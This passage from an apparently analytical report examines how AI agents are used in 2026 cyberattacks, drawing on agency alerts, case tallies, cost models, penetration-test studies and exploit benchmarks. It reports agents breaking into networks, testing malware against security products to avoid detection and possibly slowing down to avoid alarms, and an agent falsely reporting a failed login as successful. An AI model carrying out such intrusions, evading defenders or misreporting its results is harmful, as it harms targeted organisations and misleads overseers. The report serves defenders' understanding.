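This case had only two victims, but other users of Cairn may have done something similar undetected. Google has seen the tool in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and the security firm Gambit has documented criminals using it against online retailers. Eyal Sela, who wrote Gambit's report, considers Cairn more significant than ARTEX because it is a general problem-solving tool with no built-in structure for hacking, and so behaves less predictably. That could make it more likely to find something new, though a single case is far too little evidence to show this.

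### Are the weaknesses really nothing new?

CISA makes the broadest claim, that the frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks and the variety of routes attackers try, not their methods "or the vulnerabilities they target". Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, likewise sees a growing threat "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as Martin reported, but because attackers can now find weaknesses that organisations used to get away with. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* gives the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected interface between programs. The FBI speaks of "familiar techniques at machine speed".

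The MONAI Label flaw is an exception to CISA's statement if the statement covers every individual bug. CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue by 24 November, six days before the alert, and the alert names Cairn, the framework that found it. CISA more likely meant the general pattern, or types of weakness. The flaw was a new example of path traversal, which is an old type. The difference matters to defenders because knowing about a type of bug doesn't give them a patch for a new example of it.

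The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, but didn't describe the rest. Its statement that none of the weaknesses was new may be accurate for the incidents that British organisations reported, since Amazon's case happened elsewhere.

According to Constantin, the FBI's December notice describes attackers who, after the first step, chain several small misconfigurations together until they have an administrator's control. US agencies use the term "misconfiguration" broadly, so these may include missing patches or poor passwords. The FBI had already noted in November that ARTEX does well against systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps.

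Such a chain can be a novel attack path, as at Tarnbrook. Barracuda's staff could have known that one key still worked and that it gave access to other secrets, even if no one had traced the whole route. CISA's remark about a greater variety of attack paths also suggests this. "Nothing new" fairly describes most of the individual weaknesses in the public cases, but not necessarily the routes that agents make by combining them.

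### What the agencies may be missing

All three agencies base their findings on attacks that somebody noticed, and current agents are easy to notice. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes agents that used standard tools and left distinctive traces. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's records, though the FBI warns that attackers can replace it with something harmless. Investigators are therefore likely to catch careless operators more often than careful ones. The NCSC expects that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

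The most conspicuous part of an attack may also not be the part that works. Storm-0940 made 151,000 failed login attempts but got in with stolen backup credentials. At the universities, the agents made tens of thousands of failed password attempts, then took 11 minutes to get in through a zero-day. Counting what the agents targeted would classify both cases mainly as password guessing, even though the methods that succeeded were one credential theft and one zero-day.

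Amazon's evidence came from the attacker's unprotected server rather than from an alarm at a university. If the operator had required a login, the universities might have found some odd files but never learned which flaw had let the intruder in or that an agent had discovered it. Nobody knows how many similar cases have gone unrecorded. There may be none, but the agencies' reports can't establish that.

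No agency has published a count of these attacks by the route attackers used, and the public cases allow only a rough tally. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered such attacks (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no total. According to ThreatRoundup, Switzerland's cyber agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, but that total isn't broken down by route.

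| Case | How the attackers got in | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Vulnerable remote-access systems | Probably commodity |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Flaws not named | Unknown |
| Firewalls, early 2026 | Open management pages, weak passwords | Commodity |
| Tenable's campaign | Server flaws that routine tests could find | Unclear |
| South Korean lenders | "Weak security" | Unknown, perhaps commodity |
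| Japanese financial firms | Not named | Unknown |
| ConnectWise | Stolen backup-service credentials | Commodity |
| European Commission | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Barracuda | A key that nobody had cancelled | Commodity |
| East Asian universities | Zero-day in MONAI Label | Novel |

Of the ten cases, four certainly or probably belong to the commodity route and one to the novel route. If the other five all turned out to involve zero-days, the novel route would lead by six to four. That seems unlikely given the remark about the South Korean banks and Tenable's description of its case, but the tally alone can't exclude it. The ten cases also aren't a representative sample, because a company, a journalist or a victim chose to write about each one, and zero-days are more newsworthy than forgotten keys.

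It is unclear how many other incidents involved AI agents. Security firms told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches in November than a year earlier, as Greig reported, and many US departments disclosed breaches that autumn. An FBI official saw no apparent connection between ARTEX and several prominent disruptions in mid-November, including trouble on the NSA's internal network, according to ABC News.

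Ordinary security failures would probably lead novel exploits by more if we counted victims instead of campaigns. The firewall campaign alone involved more than 600 devices, while a zero-day is confirmed at two universities. The largest unknown is the number of compromised ConnectWise customers, which could be anywhere from a handful to 2,250. All of them would count as victims of credential abuse.

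## Why would AI agents make ordinary weaknesses more dangerous?

AI agents make ordinary weaknesses more dangerous mainly by lowering the cost of attacking one more organisation. High costs have protected many people who did little to protect themselves. Around 2011, two billion people used the internet and most ignored most security advice, yet fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a given year. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, everyone with a bad password would have been hacked repeatedly. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why this didn't happen.

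They argue that a criminal who wants money needs an attack to pay on average, across everyone it is tried on. They calculate the expected profit by multiplying each user's chance of falling for the attack by what the attacker would gain, adding up the results, reducing the sum by the share of frauds that banks and other services stop, and subtracting the cost of the attack. Some weaknesses are easy to exploit once but too expensive to exploit a million times. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog occasionally opens a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those accounts would yield.

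Insecure machines have escaped attack too. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 industrial control devices connected to the internet. Researchers had warned of attacks on such devices for nearly a decade, but the attacks had not come. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast based only on a count of insecure systems. But if the devices were spared because attacking them was too expensive, they will lose that protection once attacks become cheap enough.

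### Mass attacks and tailored attacks

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the targets of a *scalable* attack, such as a mass phishing email or a self-spreading worm, adds very little to its cost. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of targets, because somebody has to do some work on each one. Most types of attack are non-scalable, including any that rely on knowledge of a particular victim.

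An attacker who tailors each attack must also choose whom to attack. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) concludes that targeted attackers need victims whose value is both visible and far above average. Suppose 1 company in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. By Herley's formula, the attacker must find a visible feature about 500 times as common among the profitable companies as among the rest, and few features are that informative. Tarnbrook, the invented haulage company, is neither famous nor rich, so no skilled criminal would have spent a week reading its old backups.

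In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between breadth and depth, and that language models could let them have both. They estimate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit. When people do the work, that cost isn't proportionally lower for software with fewer users. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software, and so do honest researchers, who get little money or recognition for fixing a program that hardly anyone uses. Simple flaws can remain in obscure software for years because nobody has had a reason to look for them.

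### A lower cost per target

Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 browser extensions (small add-on programs), each with fewer than 1,000 users. Having Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. The model flagged 54 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them. Three were severe, which works out to $90 per severe flaw.

The researchers didn't think this was profitable in 2025. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of about $500 for reports of a similar type of flaw, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is presumably worth much less. The $270 also leaves out the time people spent checking the 54 reports, 35 of which were wrong. However, the paper cites an estimate that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Even a ninefold drop would cut the cost of finding each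 severe flaw to $10. The researchers also expected later models to check their own findings, which would remove most of the human labour.

Errors matter less to attackers than to most users of AI. A hospital could hardly accept a system that makes up one result in ten, but a criminal whose exploits fail one time in ten loses only about a tenth of what they could have stolen.

Cheaper attempts also let attackers be less selective about their targets. In Herley's example, if one success in 2,000 attempts were enough to cover the costs, the attacker would need a feature only five times as common among companies that are profitable to attack as among companies overall. If one in 10,000 were enough, the attacker could try a tailored attack on every company.

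Brokers charge about $700 for an ordinary account on a victim's network. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1 company in 500 has a weakness that yields such an account, so an attacker earns an average of $1.40 per company examined. A person who spent even an hour on each company would lose money. If an agent cost $1 per company, its operator would make an average profit of 40 cents per company and could leave the extortion to the buyer.

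Attackers could already check for some kinds of weakness with little effort, though. Lohn (2026) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that network scans are already automated. Attackers have long been able to search the internet for machines that lack a particular patch, and Verizon's data show that they do so constantly. Agents do little to help them find such flaws, and better models won't change that.

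Agents matter more when exploiting a weakness takes further work after a scanner reports it. At Tarnbrook, a scanner might flag the label-printing account's access to old backups, but somebody would still have to find the password in them and work out which server accepts it. Carlini and colleagues tested a similar step by searching half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300, and slightly less than 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct, but it cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. People send fewer passwords by email now, so the comparison between the two tools is more informative than the totals.

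Agents can also adapt to different systems. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent received the same password-stealing task on five web applications written in four programming languages. It altered all five correctly but failed to restart one. A criminal without such an agent would have needed either five programs or someone who knew all five systems.

### Weaknesses that organisations got away with

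Horne, the NCSC's head, applies similar reasoning to a whole country. In a speech on 3 November 2026, he blamed decades of "tech on the cheap" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Organisations saved money by putting off upgrades and using systems that were past the end of their life. Those decisions often looked sensible because the savings were certain and an attack was unlikely. Horne argues that attackers can now find these weaknesses at scale, so organisations can no longer count on being overlooked.

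A British government trial gives this some support. Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, was planned as a four-week pilot. Officials extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. Martin's report doesn't compare these results with those of an ordinary scanner or a human team, so it isn't clear how many of the issues only AI would have found.

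Horne has shortened his timetable. In June he expected hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). By November he was warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. By then, experts had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. This fits Horne's argument but doesn't prove it, because some of the rise could come from criminals using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

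### Persistence and noise

Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) already make enormous numbers of attempts, but the attempts are nearly identical. Lohn points out that a defence that stops one of them will typically stop them all. An agent can make each attempt different. If an organisation has *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through is

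1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

For example, three defences that each fail 10% of the time let through one attempt in 1,000. A thousand identical attempts would all succeed or fail together, so their chance of success would still be 0.1%, but a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one succeeding. A fourth defence of the same quality would reduce that to about 10%, and six defences in total would reduce it to 0.1%. Lohn concludes that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can offset an exponential increase in attempts.

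Agents may also learn from failure. Lohn models attackers who can beat a defence every time once they have beaten it, but who risk detection at each attempt. If there are 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is less than 5%. With only three such defences, by the same formula, a single attacker would succeed about 5% of the time, and at least one of 100 attackers would almost certainly get in.

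Ordinary weaknesses are dangerous in this model because each one weakens or removes a defence. The model may underestimate the danger because it treats the defences as separate obstacles, whereas a stolen administrator's password can get an intruder past several at once.

Patience also helps an attacker combine minor weaknesses. A company with 40 minor weaknesses has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Most are no use to an attacker, and a human would follow up only the few that looked promising. An agent can try many more. The NCSC says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes", as Martin reported in November.

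All this activity makes an attack easier to notice. Herley counts visibility among the main drawbacks of mass attacks, because they alert defenders and attract competing criminals. The agents used in the autumn of 2026 were conspicuous too, and caused a mass of account lockouts before the ConnectWise attack. But such signs protect a company only if somebody sees them, and a firm of Tarnbrook's size may have nobody who reads the logs at night.

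Noisy behavior by agents may also protect defenders less as models improve. Human attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, Lohn notes, and an agent could do the same. It would lose its advantage in speed, but waiting is a much smaller drawback for an agent than for a skilled person.

Some attackers already use agents to avoid detection. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a criminal who ran about a dozen agents in May 2026 to write malware and test it against security products, including Sophos' own. The agents did in days what would have taken a person weeks, and the criminal later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. The agents recorded near-universal success against the products, but Sophos, which has a stake in the result, found that the evidence didn't fully support this.

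### Work that still needs people

Agents reduce but don't eliminate the skill needed for a break-in. Anyone can combine a free framework such as ARTEX with a cheap model, but Sophos found one underground recruiter looking for a specialist in writing instructions for AI. Other criminals doubted that AI would help them at all, and Sophos found no confirmed cases of fully autonomous campaigns at scale.

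The harder problem for criminals is getting paid. The NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), so those who want money still have to collect it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on *money mules*, people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that no bank can reverse. Herley estimates that a mule can make only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does, and a gang that is short of mules gains nothing from an agent that steals more passwords.

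Extortion avoids part of this problem, because the victim makes the payment, often in cryptocurrency. Someone still has to decide what to demand and persuade the victim to pay, but models can help with both. In one ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspects that the criminals used AI to write a report on the stolen data, including the victim's legal risks, and then used the report to pressure the victim. Carlini and colleagues found that a model could read an Enron employee's emails and identify an extramarital affair without any hint of what to look for. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, so attackers here too will benefit as prices fall.

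Choosing targets and negotiating mostly involve reading and writing, so agents will probably take over more of both. Money laundering will change more slowly, because it depends on banks, exchanges and people willing to risk arrest. Some frauds still need someone to collect the payment in person. Sophos describes investment scammers who learned that a British victim had almost £20,000 in cash at home and sent a courier there within 24 hours.

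Competition may also limit profits. Florêncio and Herley point out that several attackers may reach the same victim and have to share the proceeds. If hundreds of people run the same free framework against the same companies, many will find the same forgotten key.

But these limits reduce criminals' income more than they reduce victims' losses. A gang that can negotiate only ten ransoms a month has little reason to stop at ten break-ins if the next thousand cost almost nothing. It could lock every victim's files and negotiate only with the ten companies that seem most likely to pay. The others would still have to rebuild their systems. Spies and saboteurs don't need to launder money, so this bottleneck doesn't limit them.

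## What do authorised tests of real and simulated networks find?

Authorised testers mostly get into networks through valid accounts and phishing messages. AI agents testing a real university network reported similarly ordinary weaknesses. Such tests are useful because testers record what they do, whereas half of the public cases of attacks with AI agents lack a clear account of how the attackers got in. But testers also follow rules that criminals ignore, which influences what they find.

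### What human testers find

The ten common misconfigurations that NSA and CISA listed in October 2023 came from years of testing. The agencies drew on *red teams*, which imitate attackers, on *blue teams*, which assess an organisation's weaknesses more systematically, and on staff who investigate real intrusions. CISA's testers alone had assessed more than 1,000 networks or parts of networks. The list is not a ranking, and the agencies gave no share for any item. It can be sorted loosely by what each weakness gives an intruder:

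| Use to an intruder | Weaknesses on the 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Getting in | Default settings and passwords; weak multifactor authentication; careless handling of passwords; poor patching |
| Getting further | Administrator rights on everyday accounts; ways around access controls; shared folders open to too many people; no barriers between parts of the network; no limits on which programs may run |
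| Staying unnoticed | Too little monitoring inside the network |

Six of the ten matter mainly after the break-in. They help an intruder who used a zero-day as much as one who used a leaked password, so fixing them protects against both. One of the agencies' examples is an office scanner that stores the login of a highly privileged account so that staff can email scanned documents. Anyone who logs in to the scanner with its factory password can use that account elsewhere in the network.

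In fiscal year 2023, CISA and the US Coast Guard tested 143 federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. In its *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), CISA attributed 41% of the successful attempts at initial access to valid accounts, such as default administrator logins, stolen passwords and former employees' accounts that nobody had closed. Links in phishing emails came next at 26%, and attacks on internet-facing applications made up less than 10%. The Coast Guard's testers cracked the stored password of a top-level administrator in 89% of their assessments.

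The Record reported a 54% share for valid accounts in an earlier set of these assessments. The difference may mean little, because CISA cautions in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* that the sample is too small to represent the country's organisations statistically.

Attackers got in through exploits in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data and through credential abuse in only 13%, nearly the reverse of CISA's results. The gap may come partly from the two years between the datasets and the different mix of organisations, but it also comes partly from the testers' instructions. CISA says its teams look for the easiest way in that will not disrupt the customer's operations. An exploit can crash a server, while logging in with a working password rarely breaks anything, so a careful tester has a reason to prefer the password even when both would work.

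Testers who stop at the easiest way in can also miss other weaknesses. Suppose that, of 100 networks, 80 have a guessable password and 50 have an undiscovered flaw in an exposed program, with no connection between the two. Testers who try passwords first will get into 80 networks that way. About ten of the remaining 20 have the flaw, so even testers skilled enough to find it would record it in only 11% of their successes. If every owner then fixed the passwords, the same testers could still get into 50 networks through the flaw. CISA's percentages are therefore good evidence that working passwords are easy to obtain, but not of how safe an organisation would be if attackers couldn't obtain them.

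Because the agents tend to take the easiest way in, the tests are a more realistic model of criminals who want money from any company than of spies who need access to a particular ministry. Such criminals also take the easiest way in and move on if there isn't one, while the spies will keep looking.

### Two tests with the same methods

CISA's most recent public account of its red teams, from August 2026, shows that the outcome of an attack can depend heavily on what happens after the break-in. The agency tested a government organisation and a water utility at the same time, with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The testers got into both through phishing. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* reports that they also used other weaknesses, including default passwords.

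At the government organisation, the testers took over several workstations, gained wider permissions and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. They also got into the security team's email, where they could see alerts about their own activity arrive and go unanswered. Starks (2026) explains in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the real alerts were lost among thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe. CISA also blamed poor communication between departments.

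At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their machines within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, CISA's testers had to ask their contacts inside the utility for a machine with the access they would have had if nobody had noticed the attack. From that machine, they gained control of much of the network before the defenders detected them again at a gateway to the equipment that runs the plant.

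*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers eventually controlled the central system for accounts and permissions in both organisations, but at the utility they got that far only because insiders had let them back in. The two networks had similar weaknesses, and the utility did better because somebody read the alerts and acted on them. Today's agents are noisy, so a team like the utility's would have a good chance of stopping them, while an organisation like the other one might not notice them at all.

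The two organisations also had not applied Microsoft's Conditional Access controls, which restrict logins by factors such as location, to accounts that programs use. The attackers who took ConnectWise's backup credentials in October used such an account. Both organisations also lacked a process for cancelling stolen login tokens.

A successful security test can leave behind a way into the network. In a case CISA published in November 2024, its red team got in through a *web shell*, a hidden page that lets anyone who finds it run commands on a server. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that an outside company had left it there after an earlier security assessment. A scanner for missing patches might not have found it, because the fault was a failure to clean up, as with the contractor's key at Barracuda.

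### Agents and professionals on one network

The best direct comparison between AI agents and human testers is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ten professionals and several agents the same task on about 8,000 machines in the computer science network of a large US research university. The network was in everyday use, and the researchers did not add or remove machines. It was reasonably well kept, with monthly vulnerability scans and strict patching rules. Everyone started with a student's permissions.

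The researchers built an agent framework called ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX). A supervising model divides up the work, other models carry it out, and a checking module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work and a mixture of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as supervisors. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only findings from the first ten because they had asked the professionals for about ten hours' work.

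Each finding earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The mixed configuration had the second-highest total score, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

| Participant | Valid findings | Submitted | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
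| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The ranking depends somewhat on the scoring. One professional submitted 13 valid findings with the highest total severity but placed fourth overall because the scoring rewarded technical difficulty. Many of those findings were outdated programs with known flaws. The mixed configuration would still have come second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid findings.

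Nearly all the security failures ARTEMIS found were ordinary. Judging by the titles in the researchers' list, five of the mixed configuration's nine valid findings were misconfigurations, such as file stores that anyone could read or write to without logging in. Two involved default passwords or missing logins, and two involved weak or outdated software. The GPT-5 configuration's six valid findings were four misconfigurations and two default passwords. In total, 13 of the 15 valid findings required no software bug, although a few were minor and would not have been enough on their own to let anyone in.

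The professionals found many of the same weaknesses. Together they reported 49 different ones, most of which only one or two people noticed. However, eight of the ten found a remote-control device that gave access to Windows machines without a login, and six found a server management system that still had its factory password. The researchers designed the scoring to reward technically harder findings over easy ones, so the abundance of ordinary weaknesses is harder to dismiss here than in CISA's tests, where the testers were looking for the easiest way in.

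The professionals also found flaws in two of the university's web applications. One would reveal users' passwords in response to a malformed request, and the other would store malicious code and run it in visitors' browsers. Both applications appear to have been the university's own, so an attack through either flaw would strictly have counted as a zero-day. ARTEMIS missed both flaws. When the researchers later gave hints to the GPT-5 configuration, it found each flaw at least once, which suggests that its difficulty was noticing where to look.

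### Where the agents did better and worse

ARTEMIS was worse than people at recognising its own mistakes. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid, while the two ARTEMIS configurations submitted 22, of which 15 were valid. In one case, ARTEMIS tried to log in with a default password, failed, and was sent back to the login page. It reported that the login had worked because the server had returned a success code, an error that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

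It also had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. This is probably why it missed the remote-control device that most of the professionals found, and reported some minor faults in the same device's web settings instead. But working through text commands helped it with an old management server. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, so the professionals gave up. Both configurations got in, and the server accepted a default password. Old equipment that people find tedious to use may therefore be less protected from agents than its owners assume.

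Agents could also pursue several leads at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at a time, and about three on average. One of the stronger professionals noted a directory server that deserved a closer look but never went back to it, while ARTEMIS found the same type of weakness and followed it up immediately. Working quickly sometimes hurt its performance, though, because it tended to submit a finding and move on where the best professionals would have used their new access to go further into the network.

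ARTEMIS's cost advantage over professionals is smaller than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 variant, which used GPT-5, placed seventh among the 15 participants. The variant that placed second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, it would cost $590, or about $66 per valid finding. A professional would cost $600, or about $87 per valid finding, based on the professionals' average of about seven each. The $18 variant's findings cost about $30 each, but more of them were minor.

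These sums also exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them. A responsible company would have to pay for some such supervision, but a criminal would not. An agent's operator can also start a hundred more copies the same afternoon, whereas training a hundred more professionals with the same skills might take years.

The framework mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's programming agent Codex and 19.4 in a simpler research framework called CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code and another framework refused the task, although their models did not refuse it in ARTEMIS. On Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A good framework apparently helps much more with deciding what to do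 among 8,000 machines than with solving a puzzle on one. A model's score on puzzles can therefore underestimate what it would do in a free tool like ARTEX.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through some activity that they would normally have blocked, so the results show what participants could find but not whether defenders would have stopped them. Ten hours is also short for a professional, since commercial tests usually last one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and later ones would probably do better on the same network, most likely by finding without help what ARTEMIS needed hints to find.

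### A simulated company in 32 steps

Finding a weakness is only part of an intrusion, and the university study gave little credit for going on to reach a final goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure how well agents can carry an attack through to its goal. The range is a simulated company network in which the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function.

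Each model made five attempts in that evaluation, with a budget of up to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models read and write. That is far more text than a model can process at once, so the software condensed earlier work along the way. The agents used standard security testing tools and others for specialised tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of the steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them. Two months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, had judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of attack steps. That judgement was fair given the results then available, but Mythos Preview's success made it out of date. Later models have broken into a much harder range, Zero Energy.

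Progress on long tasks can look sudden because errors accumulate. An agent that must complete 32 steps, succeeds at each 90% of the time and cannot retry would finish about 3% of its runs. At 95% per step it would finish 19%, and at 98%, 52%. An improvement that barely shows in single-step tests can therefore turn an agent that almost never finishes into one that finishes about half the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures overstate the effect of errors, but the pattern is the same.

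The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended simulated network, and its designers had made sure that a complete attack path existed. A real network may have no such path, and it may have a security team like the water utility's. An agent that has 20 minutes before somebody isolates the first machine it compromises faces a harder task than one with a budget of 100 million tokens and nobody watching. If an organisation ignores its alerts, however, the range is a closer approximation of its network.

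### Turning known flaws into working attacks

Another type of test covers a single step, exploiting a flaw that is already known. In an early example, *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. The sample was tiny and the model is now very old, but the gap still shows how much easier a published description made the task.

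CVE-Bench, a larger benchmark from 2025, contains 40 serious flaws in web applications. At first, the best agents exploited only about 13% of them. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that leading models scored about half or less on CVE-Bench and similar tests. They suspected that these benchmarks missed something, because criminals were already often using AI successfully. By May 2026, models were doing well on many of the older benchmarks, and researchers needed a harder one.

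*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 193 from the core of the Linux operating system, and 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, often only making the program crash. The agent then has two hours to use that input to gain control of the machine, which it proves by retrieving a secret it could not otherwise read.

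Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120, or 13%. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model on more than 15. The researchers ran these tests with the standard defences switched off, including one that shuffles a program's layout in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. When they switched the defences back on and repeated the successful attempts, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's previously successful attacks and 83% of GPT-5.5's, even though the flaws remained unpatched.

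| Model | Successes, defences off | Still successful, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The scores probably understate what the models could do in May. Each model had one attempt per flaw and no specialised tools, and Mythos Preview exploited more flaws when the researchers extended its time limit from two hours to six. Across all models, including the longer runs, agents exploited 239 of the 898 flaws. Some of the rest may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

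GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per flaw, including the failures, or about $260 per working exploit. If only the 21 exploits that survived the standard defences are counted, each cost at least $1,480. A criminal could buy two accounts from a broker for that amount. Buying an account will often be better value for attacking a single organisation, but an exploit may work against thousands.

The researchers had special permission to use the models without the companies' safety filters. OpenAI's normal filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it did anything in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, succeeded on just four flaws. An attacker used a later version of it against South Korean lenders. In May, the models that criminals could use without much interference were far behind the best ones at this task, so criminals using them had more reason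 to rely on passwords and misconfigurations.

Success in ExploitGym falls partly under both routes. The flaws are known, so an attack on an unpatched machine would belong to the commodity route. But an attacker who discovers a zero-day must also turn a crash into control over a machine, so an agent that gets better at exploiting known flaws also gets better at exploiting new ones.

### What planted weaknesses leave open

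The builders of a range or benchmark decide which weaknesses it contains. If an agent enters a simulated company through a planted default password, that shows the agent can break in this way, but not that attackers using it would choose to. Likewise, ExploitGym contains no forgotten passwords, so its results can't show that attackers will prefer exploits.

ExploitGym found that agents sometimes exploit a different flaw from the one they are given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times but used a different flaw in 69 of those cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of 210. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the original. More rarely, it decided that the original wouldn't work and searched the rest of the program. Wang and colleagues didn't count these cases as successes, and the models may already have known some of the alternative flaws, since the programs were old versions.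 Even so, the agents behaved much like CISA's testers, who also take the easiest way in.

A better test of preference would give capable agents a network with both kinds of weakness and no instructions about which to use. The university network came close, because nobody had planted weaknesses in it and the professionals found both flaws in custom software and default passwords. ARTEMIS reported almost entirely misconfigurations and default passwords, but this is little evidence of a preference because it had missed the flaws in the custom software.

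## Can AI agents find and exploit flaws that nobody knew about?

AI agents can find software flaws that nobody knew about and turn some of them into working exploits. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models also broke into a hardened network by a route its builders hadn't planned. ARTEMIS, the agent framework that missed two flaws in a university's web applications in 2025, used models much weaker than newer ones. But public claims about newer models often treat several different abilities as one.

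Breaking in through an unknown flaw takes four steps, and a model that is excellent at the first can still be very bad at the last. Suppose an intruder wants to enter Tarnbrook, the invented haulage company, through an unknown flaw in its remote-login software. The intruder first has to *find* a flaw, for example by noticing that the program never checks the length of a username. The second step is *proving that it matters*, because the mistake is harmless if an earlier part of the program already rejects long usernames. The third is *turning the flaw into an exploit*, because an overlong username may only crash the program, which wouldn't give the intruder access. The last is *using the exploit within a whole intrusion*, which here means getting from a login server with nothing valuable on it to the company's payroll.

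### Finding flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company calls these zero-days, although attackers had not necessarily exploited any of them. Anthropic held the model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own software first.

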